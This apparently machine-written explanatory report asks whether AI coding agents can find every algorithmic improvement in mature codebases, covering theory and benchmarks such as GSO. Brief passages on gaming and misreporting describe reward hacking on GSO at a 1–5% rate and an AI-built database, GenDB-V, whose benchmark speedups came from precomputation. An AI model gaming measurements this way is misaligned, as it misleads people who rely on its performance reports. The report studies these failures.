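# Can AI coding agents be trusted to find every algorithmic improvement in a mature codebase?

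## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits, runs and measures code in a loop, with little or no human steering. The agent framework is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. Since about the end of 2025, engineers have been giving these agents performance work, which means making an existing program run faster or do the same job with less memory or fewer machines. This work used to require a patient specialist. It is hardest in a mature codebase, such as a database engine or a popular numerical library, which has been in use for years and which skilled people have already optimised. Speeding up a mature codebase is a better test of an agent than speeding up a beginner's script, because the agent has to find something that the experts missed or never had time for. Once agents have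 done that a few times, people start to wonder whether they can trust an agent to find every improvement.

Optimists can point to a good deal of support. In August 2026 the software engineer Dan Luu published an essay titled *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*. A month later, three Anthropic engineers wrote of the company's model, "Once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster" (Wang, Attard and G., 2026, *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*). Other people describe agents confidently making wrong changes. Don Syme of GitHub's research group, who had tried agents on performance work a year earlier, wrote, "Sometimes it works. Sometimes it's delusional" (Syme, 2025, *Towards Semi-automatic Agentic Performance Engineering*). In February 2026 an AI agent that blogs under the name MJ Rathbun tried to speed up the plotting library matplotlib by replacing all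 52 uses of one array-joining function with supposedly faster alternatives. The project's automated build failed almost at once because the replacement did not allow for arrays with different numbers of dimensions (Rathbun, 2026, *First Open Source Contribution*).

The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Luu claims that someone who knows nothing about performance, but uses language models competently, can now produce software with "decent performance". Luu also warns that an agent told only to optimise will often make bad mistakes that a person has to catch.

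Few people, if any, claim that agents will find every improvement. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher behind autoresearch, a system in which an agent keeps improving one piece of code, comes fairly close. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate "can be autoresearched by an agent swarm". His claim covers where agents can search, but not how much they will find there. Elon Musk told xAI staff in early 2026 that AI can produce far more efficient machine code than any compiler, a remark that the essay *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* criticizes. Even if AI did beat every compiler, its code could still be improved further. In *Fast and Hard Code*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) noted growing talk of language models being "exceptional at optimizing code without regressing behavior", but he was describing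 a general sentiment, and nobody who shared it had promised that the models would find every improvement.

But people can rely on the strong form without stating it. A team that lets an agent run until it stops, and then treats performance work as finished, has assumed that the agent found every available improvement.

### Four readings of the claim

"Agents can optimise this code" might mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

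1. *Existence*: agents find some improvements.
2. *Expert parity*: agents find the improvements that an expert would find.
3. *Exhaustion*: agents continue until further search, by anyone, finds nothing.
4. *Completeness*: agents find every improvement that exists.

One careful before-and-after measurement is enough to show that an agent found at least one improvement in a given codebase, provided the gain also appears on a held-out workload, meaning inputs the agent could not see or tune on. Most published success stories are evidence of this kind.

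Expert parity is usually tested by giving an agent a project as it stood just before an expert sped it up, then scoring the agent's change against the expert's, which is called the expert reference. Luu expects that agents can beat a good performance engineer on a bounded, well-defined problem but do worse on an open-ended one, where someone has to judge what is worth optimising.

Testing whether an agent has exhausted a codebase requires a second searcher. If a newer model, an agent with a larger budget or a human expert finds a speedup in code that the first agent had declared finished, the first agent had not exhausted it. Running the same agent again is a much weaker check, because it may well stop too early for the same reason both times.

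One missed improvement is enough to refute the claim that an agent found every improvement in a codebase. Confirming the claim would require independent knowledge of what there was to find, because even an agent that has found a thousand improvements may have missed one.

### How an agent optimises a program

An agent doing performance work repeats a loop. It runs the program under a profiler, a tool that records how much time the program spends in each function, and uses the profile to form a hypothesis about which work is wasteful. It edits the code, runs the project's tests to check that the results have not changed, and times the program again on a fixed workload, meaning the same inputs and pattern of use. If the program got faster, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it reverts the edit and tries something else. The software company Software Mansion says the loop depends on a goal that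 a script can measure, a test suite strong enough to expose broken changes, and making one change at a time, since it is otherwise unclear which edit helped.

In *Busting performance issues, AI edition*, a developer ran this loop on bytecode, a Python library for generating and modifying Python's low-level instructions, using the free model MiniMax M2.5. The workload was a script that took one piece of compiled code apart and reassembled it as often as it could in a second. At the start it managed 203 rounds. Working from a detailed profile, the agent found an algorithm whose cost grew with the square of the input size, removed some needless validation, trimmed the overhead of frequent function calls, and reached 237 rounds after about 15 minutes, a gain of 17%. (The developer had to ask it to include the tests in the loop.)

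The developer then started again from the same code, without giving the agent the profile. This time the agent chose a less detailed profiler itself, was still undecided after 15 minutes, and had gained less than 5% after half an hour, when the test suite crashed with a segmentation fault (an illegal memory access). The size of the gap means little because each condition was run only once, with one model. But the same wasteful code was there both times, and whether the agent found it seems to have depended on the quality of the profile.

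*PerfAgent* (July 2026) gives a more general account of where the loop fails and why agents fall short of experts in real repositories. Agents miss the real bottleneck, stop after the first patch that passes, and test too narrowly, so a patch can be fast on the target workload but break something elsewhere.

Stopping early matters most for exhaustion. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) describes a clear case. Claude Opus 4.5 had written a new version of UMAP, an algorithm that compresses data with many dimensions into a few. The data scientist Max Woolf told the agent to keep iterating until the benchmarks stopped improving and the code was "as fast as it can be". The agent changed a few parameters, gained very little speed and stopped. Woolf then set a pass-or-fail target that required every benchmark to run at least 1.2 times as fast as a fixed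 baseline. The agent reached the target and went on to exceed it.

The wording of the prompt changed when the agent stopped, so an agent's stopping is poor evidence that the code can't be improved further. Woolf adds that each leading model since Opus 4.5 has produced better optimisations, with cumulative gains of 2 to 20 times depending on the domain, which suggests that the earlier models stopped well short of the limit. This code was newly written and had more room for improvement than a mature codebase would have, but that makes stopping early a worse failure, since there was more left to find.

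### Kinds of improvement

The question of this report concerns algorithmic improvements: changes to the method of computation, or to its data structures, that reduce the work done. Here a shop wants to flag orders from blocked customers:

```python
# before: searches the whole list again for every order
flagged = [o for o in orders if o.customer in blocked_list]

# after: builds a hash table once, then does one lookup per order
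blocked = set(blocked_list)
flagged = [o for o in orders if o.customer in blocked]
```

With 10,000 orders and 10,000 blocked customers, the first version may need 100 million comparisons. The second needs roughly 20,000 steps, and its advantage grows as the lists get longer.

Implementation tuning keeps the method and executes it faster. Both versions below multiply and add once per number, but the second does so in compiled code that runs straight through a block of memory:

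```python
# before
total = 0.0
for x in values:
    total += x * x

# after: values is a NumPy array of floating-point numbers
total = np.dot(values, values)
```

The gain can be large, but it is usually a roughly constant factor, whatever the size of the input.

A parameter change is the smallest sort of tuning. It leaves the code alone and alters a number, here the size of the chunks in which a program reads a file:

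```python
f = open(path, "rb", buffering=4096)       # before
f = open(path, "rb", buffering=1_048_576)  # after
```

A design improvement changes how code is organised so that people can understand, change or extend it more easily:

```python
# before: the tax rate sits in two places
def price(order):  return order.net * 1.2
def refund(order): return order.returned * 1.2

# after: one place to edit when the rate changes
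def with_tax(amount): return amount * 1.2
def price(order):  return with_tax(order.net)
def refund(order): return with_tax(order.returned)
```

The program does not get faster (the extra function call may even slow it slightly), so a loop that keeps only measured speedups would discard this change.

Real changes are harder to classify than these. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,260 performance pull requests, half by agents and half by people. (A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers merge or reject.) It sorts them using a catalogue of 59 optimisation patterns, of which six concern the algorithm and four the choice of data structure. The other 49 cover areas including memory use, loops, input and output, database access, build settings and code structure. Three language models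 labelled each pull request independently, and for 177 of them no two models chose the same label. The researchers inspected 20 of those cases and found that about half spanned several categories. Readers can therefore learn very little from a headline such as "3x faster" about whether an agent improved an algorithm, and any count of algorithmic improvements will depend somewhat on who classifies the changes.

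### Speedup, averages and Amdahl's law

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time, on the same workload and machine. A job that took 10 seconds and now takes 4 has a speedup of 2.5.

Averaging speedups needs some care. Suppose a change makes one workload twice as fast and another half as fast. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like progress, although the two effects cancel as ratios. The geometric mean multiplies the *n* speedups together and takes the *n*th root:

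(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1. The geometric mean also reduces the effect of outliers. The thirteen speedups that Wang and colleagues report for claude.ai have a geometric mean of 3.1 and an ordinary average of about 4.1, which is higher largely because one of the speedups is 19. But the geometric mean gives every benchmark equal weight, which, as Luu notes in *The benchmarkpocalypse*, another essay of August 2026, probably does not match how people use the software.

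A large speedup in one function can also vanish in the program as a whole. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when a part that takes a share *p* of the original running time becomes *s* times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a function accounts for 5% of a program's running time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of 1 / (0.95 + 0.005), or about 1.05. Deleting the function would give 1 / 0.95, which is still about 1.05. In *AI Agents for Performance* (2026), the Netflix engineer Rajat Shah traces 8.8% of the processor time in a profile to a pattern whose running time grew with the square of its input size. A perfect fix could cut the total processor work by a factor of at most 1.10. That may save a lot of money at Netflix's scale, but most users would never notice the difference.

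In a mature codebase, earlier engineers have usually dealt with the function that took half the running time. The remaining improvements tend to be spread over many places and worth a few per cent each, which makes them easy to miss or to confuse with measurement noise.

### Why success stories cannot show completeness

Precision and recall are measures from information retrieval that distinguish correctness from thoroughness. Precision is the share of an agent's proposed improvements that are real, and recall is the share of all real improvements that the agent found. Completeness is the claim that recall is 100%. If 40 real improvements exist and an agent proposes 25, of which 20 are real, its precision is 20/25, or 80%, and its recall is 20/40, or 50%. An agent that proposed only one correct change would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.5%.

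Amdahl's law implies that missing even one improvement can substantially reduce a program's overall speedup. Suppose a program spends its time equally in twenty functions, each of which could run ten times faster. An agent that finds all twenty improvements makes the program ten times faster. Finding nineteen makes it 6.9 times faster, and finding ten makes it only 1.8 times faster.

Someone who writes up a success knows, at best, the 25 proposals and the 20 that worked. Often the reader learns only about the 20, because the loop reverts its failures and people seldom publish runs that went nowhere. Even the count of 20 may be wrong. Peng and colleagues looked at pull requests that offered some evidence for their performance claims and found that only about half reported any performance metric, for agents and humans alike. Measured gains can also mislead. An agent built a regex engine for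 Luu that scored well on the benchmarks it was tuned on but poorly on others. Measuring precision therefore requires someone independent to rerun the changes, as *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did with speedups that agents had claimed for rejected fixes.

None of this shows how many improvements are available. More success stories only raise the number found. An expert's list helps somewhat: if the expert found 40 improvements and the agent finds 30 of them, the agent missed at least ten, but nobody knows what both of them missed. The count also depends on the goal. Storing results for reuse, for example, saves time but uses more memory, so it may be an improvement on one server and a mistake on another. In a few narrow cases, a mathematical proof shows that no faster method can exist, so there are no improvements left to find.

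## When it can be proved that no improvement is left

Nobody can build a tool that supplies such a proof for every program. Compiler writers call this the full employment theorem, because it guarantees their work will never be finished. Despite the joking name, it is a real theorem with a short proof.

### Why no optimiser is perfect

The theorem concerns a perfect size optimiser, a tool that takes any program and returns the shortest program with the same behaviour. Anyone who owned one could use it to solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. The argument runs as follows:

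1. Take any program Q and any input x, and suppose someone wants to know whether Q halts on x.
2. Write a new program P that runs Q on x, throws away anything Q prints, and stops if Q stops.
3. If Q never halts on x, then P runs forever and prints nothing. An empty infinite loop does the same, so the perfect optimiser must turn P into the shortest infinite loop, which on most machines is one instruction that jumps to itself.
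4. If Q does halt on x, then P halts too, and the optimiser must return a program that halts.
5. Look at what came out. If it is the one-instruction loop, Q never halts on x. If it is anything else, Q halts.

These steps would settle the halting problem, so a perfect size optimiser cannot exist.

Speed matters more than size here, but a similar trick works for speed. Consider this function, in which `halts_within` runs Q on x for at most n steps:

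```python
def f(n):
    return 1 if halts_within(Q, x, n) else 0
```

If Q never halts, `f` always returns 0, and the fastest equivalent returns 0 without reading n. If Q does halt, the result of `f` depends on n, so every correct version has to read n before returning. Someone with a perfect speed optimiser could therefore learn whether Q halts by running the optimised version once and checking whether it reads n.

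So far, every program might still have a fastest version that nobody can reliably find. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program at all. Pick any computable rate of improvement, for example a square root. Blum's speedup theorem guarantees a function such that, for every program that computes it in time T(x), another program computes it in time T′(x), where

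T′(x)² ≤ T(x) for all but finitely many inputs x.

On an input where the first program takes a million steps, the second takes at most a thousand. The theorem applies to the second program too, so a third takes at most about 32 steps on all but finitely many inputs, and so on without end. Blum constructed these functions for the proof, and they have little in common with what ordinary software computes.

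### What the theorems leave open

The full employment theorem rules out an optimiser that finds every improvement in every possible program, but it doesn't rule out an agent making one mature codebase as fast as it can be. It also doesn't show how much an imperfect optimiser misses, or how often. And it gives human experts no advantage over agents, since nobody has a method for deciding the halting problem.

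Blum's endless chain of faster programs also ends on a fixed workload. Processing a finite list of inputs takes a whole number of machine steps, and that number can't fall forever, so some program must reach the minimum. In principle, someone could find it. If the current program needs a billion steps, they could list every program up to some chosen length, run each for at most a billion steps, and keep the fastest one that gives the right answers. The step limit avoids the halting problem because every run ends. But the search is hopeless in practice because there are more than 10^240 possible programs of only 100 bytes.

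A successful search for the fastest program on a fixed list of inputs would often return one that stores the answers. Ruling out such programs means requiring correct results on all inputs, including those outside the workload. By Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets that requirement. People can still prove that particular programs meet it, but they can prove that a search has found every improvement only if they can also show that no faster program meets the requirement.

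### Matching a lower bound

A lower bound is a proof that every method of a given kind needs at least a certain amount of work. If a known method needs exactly that amount, no method of that kind can improve on it.

Sorting five items by comparing pairs is a small example. Five items can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and the method has to tell all of them apart. Each comparison has two outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, which is too few. The minimum number of comparisons is therefore at least seven, which is log₂ 120 rounded up.

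Seven comparisons are also enough to sort five items. The first three compare two pairs and then the larger items of those pairs. After some relabelling, this gives a < b < d and c < d. The next two insert the fifth item, e, into the chain a, b, d by comparing it first with b and then with either a or d. The chain now has at most three items below d. Since c is also below d, the last two comparisons are enough to place it among them.

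The counting argument sometimes gives a minimum that is too low. For twelve items it gives 29 comparisons, but the true minimum is 30, which Mark Wells established by computer search in 1965. The proof for five items covers only methods that compare items, and it counts only comparisons. Two programs that both make seven comparisons can run at different speeds, because a processor also spends time moving data and recovering from wrong predictions about which branch the program will take.

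Matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the running time of scientific software and neural networks, also got a matching bound in November 2026. The textbook method multiplies two n × n matrices with n³ multiplications, and researchers spent decades lowering the exponent. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch recounts the final steps in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Google DeepMind brought the exponent below 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. Gasarch thought 2.25 might be optimal and would have grown more confident after a month without progress, but it hadn't occurred to him that anyone would prove it. Then OpenAI proved that any arithmetic circuit (a fixed network of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions) needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

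This settles the exponent for arithmetic circuits but leaves a lot of room for improving a library. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the textbook method uses a billion multiplications, while the lower bound is only about 2.8 million. The exponent describes how the work grows with matrix size but omits constant factors, so a method with the optimal exponent may still be slower than the textbook one at every size people use. Computers also store numbers as bits, and a program can manipulate those bits in ways that an arithmetic circuit cannot. Gasarch notes that nobody has proved the bound for Boolean circuits, which work on bits.

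For most problems there is no matching bound, and until recently researchers often relied on a conjecture instead. One such conjecture concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A well-known algorithm takes about n² steps for n numbers, and most experts believed that nobody could lower the exponent. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes Gasarch's notes from two years earlier on why people believed this. The first reason was that many had tried and failed, which Gasarch already called "not mathematical evidence".

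In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) showed that this belief was wrong by presenting an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. It also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model generated the original proof. Williams and a student had tried the same approach years before with different mathematical ingredients, and the student's notes had gone untouched since March 2023. So even specialists who suspect the right approach can miss an improvement for years.

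Other lower bounds are conditional, meaning that their proofs assume an unproved hypothesis. Many relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the bounds that depended on it may still be true. But those proofs no longer support them, so the bounds now give engineers less reason to stop looking for a faster method.

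### Searching every short program

For very short pieces of code, a computer can try everything. In 1987 Alexia Massalin published a "superoptimizer", a program that goes through sequences of machine instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that computes the desired function. Every shorter sequence has then already failed, so the result is as short as possible. (Ordinary optimising compilers make no such promise. They apply a list of known improvements and stop.)

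The cost explodes with length because each additional instruction multiplies the number of candidates. Suppose there are 100 choices for each instruction, counting its operands, and a computer checks a billion sequences per second:

| Length | Sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 instructions | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 8 instructions | 10¹⁶ | about 4 months |
| 12 instructions | 10²⁴ | about 32 million years |

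Real superoptimisers discard many candidates early, which lets them handle somewhat longer programs, but a large program contains millions of instructions. Checking a candidate can also take a lot of computation. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, which is too many to test, so the tool needs a mathematical proof that the candidate is correct. Superoptimisers usually avoid loops because a loop may never end.

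Superoptimising each piece of a big program also doesn't make the whole program optimal. In the earlier example of the shop with blocked customers, a superoptimiser might find the shortest possible instructions for comparing two customers, but it would never find the hash table by searching within that code.

### A hardware floor

In larger programs, the hardware can sometimes provide a lower bound on running time. A program cannot finish before the data it has to read has travelled from memory to the processor. Thomas Neumann, a researcher who works on the Umbra database engine, used this limit to check some reported speedups in Database Architects' blog post *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (November 2026).

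The workload was TPC-H, a standard benchmark of 22 analytical queries, such as totalling a company's sales under various conditions. At the size Neumann considered, the queries read roughly 15 GB of compressed data between them. The test machine can move 54 GB per second from memory, so reading alone takes

15 GB ÷ 54 GB/s ≈ 0.28 seconds, or 280 milliseconds.

Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to run all 22 queries, so even a perfect engine could be faster by a factor of at most 540 / 280, or about 1.9.

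Unlike the proof about sorting, this result leaves open how many improvements remain in Umbra, and there might be hundreds. But it limits how much time all of them together could save, which is often what a team deciding whether to continue wants to know. The shortest possible running time may well be longer than 280 milliseconds, because the processor also has to match up records and compute totals, and some of that work may not fit into the time spent waiting for data. The speedup can therefore be at most 1.9, and even that may not be possible.

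The calculation holds only if the engine reads those 15 GB after the clock starts. Neumann acknowledges that better compression could reduce the amount somewhat, but not tenfold. Sharing reads between queries would also reduce it. The uncompressed data set is only about 10 GB, so the 22 queries must read some parts more than once, and an engine that received all the queries together could answer several in a single pass over the data.

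Precomputation changes far more. A shop that updates a running total with every sale can report its revenue without reading a single old order. Some of the work has moved to recording each sale, which now takes slightly longer, but a benchmark that times only the report will show an enormous speedup. This is how GenDB-V, a database system written by AI agents, achieved its reported speedups of 22 times and more over Umbra without exceeding any physical limit.

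Whether precomputation counts as an improvement depends on the job. A dashboard that shows the same ten figures every morning should probably store them. An analyst who asks a new question each time gains nothing from stored answers to old ones, and may lose time whenever the data changes. So the 1.9 limit applies to an engine that starts from the stored data and answers each query separately. Anyone who says a database is within a factor of two of optimal needs to state those conditions, or an agent will find a way around them.

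### The set of known improvements can grow

A codebase can also fall behind without anyone changing it. A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest cost, subject to linear constraints. Airlines use linear programs to schedule crews. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for solving them.

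As Huiberts, who studies optimisation algorithms, explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, researchers had known how to solve linear programs in weakly polynomial time since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in the late 1970s. The running time of such a method grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of constraints, the number of variables, and the number of bits needed to write down the data. If the coefficients have 100 digits each instead of two, the ellipsoid method may need more arithmetic operations, as well as more time for each one. Researchers still lacked a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of operations depends only on the number of constraints and variables. Huiberts counted the existence of such an algorithm among the two big open problems in the field.

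An agent that went through a linear-programming solver in October 2026 could have applied every method in the literature and still missed this one, which appeared in November. An agent able to solve a famous open problem might have discovered it earlier, but a team that uses an agent to speed up a solver can hardly expect that. A realistic claim of completeness therefore has to be relative to the methods known on a certain date.

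That date now matters a good deal. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on Fortnow's website, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, including faster algorithms for Fourier transforms and for multiplying whole numbers. Not all of them came with computer-checked proofs. Stronger models make a search of existing code more thorough, but they also produce new algorithms, which add to the improvements a later search could find.

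Many of these additions have no practical value. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks improved algorithms, lists a new bound for whole-number multiplication. The old running time was proportional to n log n, and the new bound lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 minus about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Even ignoring constant factors, this would save less than one part in 10⁵⁴ of the running time on any number that fits in a computer. The new 3SUM exponent would save under 2% on a list of a billion numbers.

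OpenAI's algorithm for satisfiability, which refuted the exponential time hypothesis, is an extreme case. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that the version achieving the main bound just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical solvers use.

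There are good reasons to doubt that the new linear-programming algorithm would speed up a real solver. It keeps coefficients with very many digits from being a problem, but these seldom arise because solvers mostly store coefficients as 64-bit floating-point numbers. Worst-case theory has also been a poor guide to speed in this field. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), mathematicians proved in 1972 that the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs, can take exponentially long, yet it is fast in practice. The ellipsoid method had a much better guarantee but never displaced the simplex method.

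Huiberts gives a further reason when discussing the other problem OpenAI solved that week, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerned how many steps can separate two corners of a high-dimensional shape. It is false, so the simplex method, as theorists usually describe it, cannot run in polynomial time. But Huiberts expects little practical effect, because working simplex codes use many tricks that the theoretical description omits, such as slightly altering the constraints or costs.

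But theory has produced a faster solver before. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the set of feasible solutions instead of along its edges. After years of engineering, most commercial solvers now include a descendant of it. The new algorithm was less than two weeks old in early December 2026, and it will count as an improvement to a particular solver only once someone has implemented it and measured a speedup on its users' problems.

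## Tests against speedups that experts had already found

For most software, nobody can prove how much improvement is left, but researchers can find code where at least one improvement was possible because a person later made it. Several teams have built benchmarks for coding agents this way. They take the version of a popular open-source project from just before an expert made it faster. They give the agent that version and a workload, let it edit the code, and run tests to check that the results have not changed. Then they time the workload on the original code, the agent's version, and the expert's version. If the expert made the workload run five times faster and the agent made it run four times faster, the agent achieved 80% of the expert's speedup.

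This is a direct test of expert parity, one improvement at a time, and any shortfall also refutes completeness for that codebase.

### One task from start to finish

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 such tasks from ten codebases, with 70 coming from the numerical library NumPy and the data-analysis library pandas. The researchers used a language model to search each project's history for performance-related changes and to write test programs, which they ran on the code before and after each change. They kept the changes that gave a clear speedup on several tests, then reviewed those by hand.

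One task concerns `numpy.char.replace`, a function that replaces a piece of text in every string of an array. A typical test downloads *Pride and Prejudice*, splits it into lines, mixes in 1,000 random strings and makes three replacements, such as turning " the " into " THE ". The agent gets the old NumPy source code, one test script, the commands for rebuilding the library and three hours to work. Its instructions are to make the script faster, keep the library's behaviour the same and not tailor the change to the script's inputs. Other tests, the held-out workloads, use the same function in different ways and stay hidden until the scoring.

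OpenAI's o4-mini overrode the function in Python instead of changing NumPy's compiled code. Its version joined all the strings into one, separated by null characters, ran the replacement once and split the result. NumPy gives every string in an array the same fixed width, but the agent overlooked this and put its results back into an array of the old width.

```python
a = np.array(["cat"])           # room for 3 characters per string
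np.char.replace(a, "a", "oo")   # correct result: "coot"
                                # agent's version: "coo"
```

The attempt failed the tests because of the missing letters. The expert had written C++ code that first calculates how much space the new strings need.

A correct patch succeeds only if it also reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. Shetty and colleagues combine the tests within a task using the harmonic mean, which for *n* speedups is

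n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

GSO averages speedups across tests with the harmonic mean because one very large speedup cannot hide a slowdown. If a patch makes one test ten times slower and another a thousand times faster, the geometric mean of the speedups is 10, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2. An agent's GSO score is the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt.

### From under 5% to 44%

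When Shetty and colleagues published the benchmark in May 2025, each of the six models they tested solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved none. o4-mini also struggled to implement the right idea when given it. The researchers gave it written plans that described the expert's optimisation, including which files to change, and it succeeded on only 5.7% of the tasks. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini matched the expert on 21% of the tasks where the expert had changed only Python, but on only 4% of those that also involved C or a similar low-level language.

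Those scores are out of date. OpenAI's o3 led the leaderboard in the summer, according to GSO (2025), and late that year GSO announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. At the end of April 2026, the official scores were 26.5% for Opus 4.5 and 41.2% for Opus 4.6, as collected in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). By July, Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page had Claude Opus 4.7 in first place with 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is three tasks, which could easily be luck. The page has no scores for models released since then, so the best current agents may well do better.

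These scores probably all have no deduction for cheating. GSO had no automatic cheating detector in May 2025. It now publishes adjusted scores in a separate column, but Chen and colleagues and the Stanford lab seem to report the unadjusted ones. The deduction would probably be a few percentage points, since Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, still found a hack rate of 1–5% with the 95% threshold.

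Taken at face value, 44.1% means that Opus 4.7 fell short on 57 of the 102 tasks. In each of those, a person had already written a faster version of the code.

### How the scoring changes the picture

The best published score on another benchmark looks much worse, at 0.225 for Claude Opus 4.5. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, built 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, wrote the workloads by hand and used each project's own tests to check correctness. They score each task by dividing the agent's speedup by the expert's, then combine the scores with a harmonic mean. Low scores pull a harmonic mean down sharply, so 0.225 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent usually achieved less than a quarter of the expert's speedup.

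In fact it beat the expert on 43% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% and scored even lower, at 0.148. The harmonic mean that protects GSO against one lucky test makes this benchmark extremely sensitive to one disaster. The lowest possible score for a task is 0.001, so an agent that exactly matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit this floor on the last one would get

498 / (497 + 1/0.001) ≈ 0.33.

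An agent's score on a task can fall to the floor if it breaks a test and the expert's speedup was a thousandfold or more. Chen and colleagues calculated that a single task carried a third of the weight in Opus 4.5's overall score. They then raised the floor to 0.5, which limits how much any one task can lower the overall score. Opus 4.6's overall score rose from 0.155 to 0.952, and its median ratio was 1.006, so it was level with the expert on a typical task. The original score may be the right one for someone who worries about rare disasters. The share of tasks on which an agent matches the expert is a much more useful measure of how many known improvements it can find.

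He, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a third benchmark, *SWE-Perf*, from 140 tasks in nine Python projects. They told the agent which functions to speed up and timed the projects' existing unit tests. They report the largest gain that the timings clearly support, which they find by reducing the old running times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, until the new version is no longer significantly faster. Experts averaged 10.85% by this measure. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands framework, averaged 2.26%, and it fell further behind on tests that ran longer and on tasks with more target functions.

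But most of those expert gains can't be reproduced reliably. Chen and colleagues replayed every expert patch three times on each of four types of cloud machine. Only 11 of the 140 SWE-Perf patches passed the benchmark's own entry rule every time, and the median change in running time was 0.03%. An agent shouldn't be faulted for missing a speedup that disappears on another machine. A larger share of patches passed every time in the other two benchmarks, with 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency and 39 of 102 in GSO. GSO's low count comes largely from its strict rule, since 91 of its patches were faster than the original code in every replay.

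### What agents miss

Agents often work on the wrong part of the program. Ma and colleagues traced the experts' speedups to individual functions and found that over 68% of the gains came from functions the agents never edited. When agents did worse than the expert, they had also typically stopped early, after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed.

Sometimes an agent finds the right code to change but speeds up only the easy case. In one pandas task, the slow step was a comparison that converted its results into general-purpose Python objects. The expert avoided the conversion altogether and made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided it only for data with no missing values and made the workload 2.3 times faster.

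Fixes of this kind do well on a benchmark with one workload per task and worse in general use. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *FORMULACODE*, therefore went to 70 scientific Python projects whose developers already maintain performance tests. Each of their 957 tasks comes with about 265 workloads on average. Their score, which they call advantage, is roughly the agent's speedup minus the expert's across all of a task's workloads, so an agent that merely copies the expert's fix gets zero. (*SWE-Opt*, another 2026 benchmark, likewise uses several workloads per task, and measures memory as well as running time.)

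Sehgal and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent framework on 108 of the tasks. All seven made the code faster overall but had a negative advantage. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and others from 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date, but its pattern is informative. Every combination did better than the experts where the expert had split work across processors or grouped it into batches, and worse where the expert had moved work out of Python into compiled code or whole-array operations, which fits what Shetty and colleagues found.

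The experts also made better trade-offs. Their changes slowed some workloads considerably but still gave the largest overall speedup. An agent that discards any edit that slows a workload would never find such improvements.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents do worst in the most mature projects, where experts have already made the easy improvements. When Sehgal and colleagues grouped projects by popularity on GitHub, agents did worst in the second most popular fifth, where experts had also gained the least. In the most popular fifth, agents came close to the experts again. Popularity is only a rough proxy for maturity, and with 108 tasks in total, each group has few.

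### Guiding the agent with a profiler

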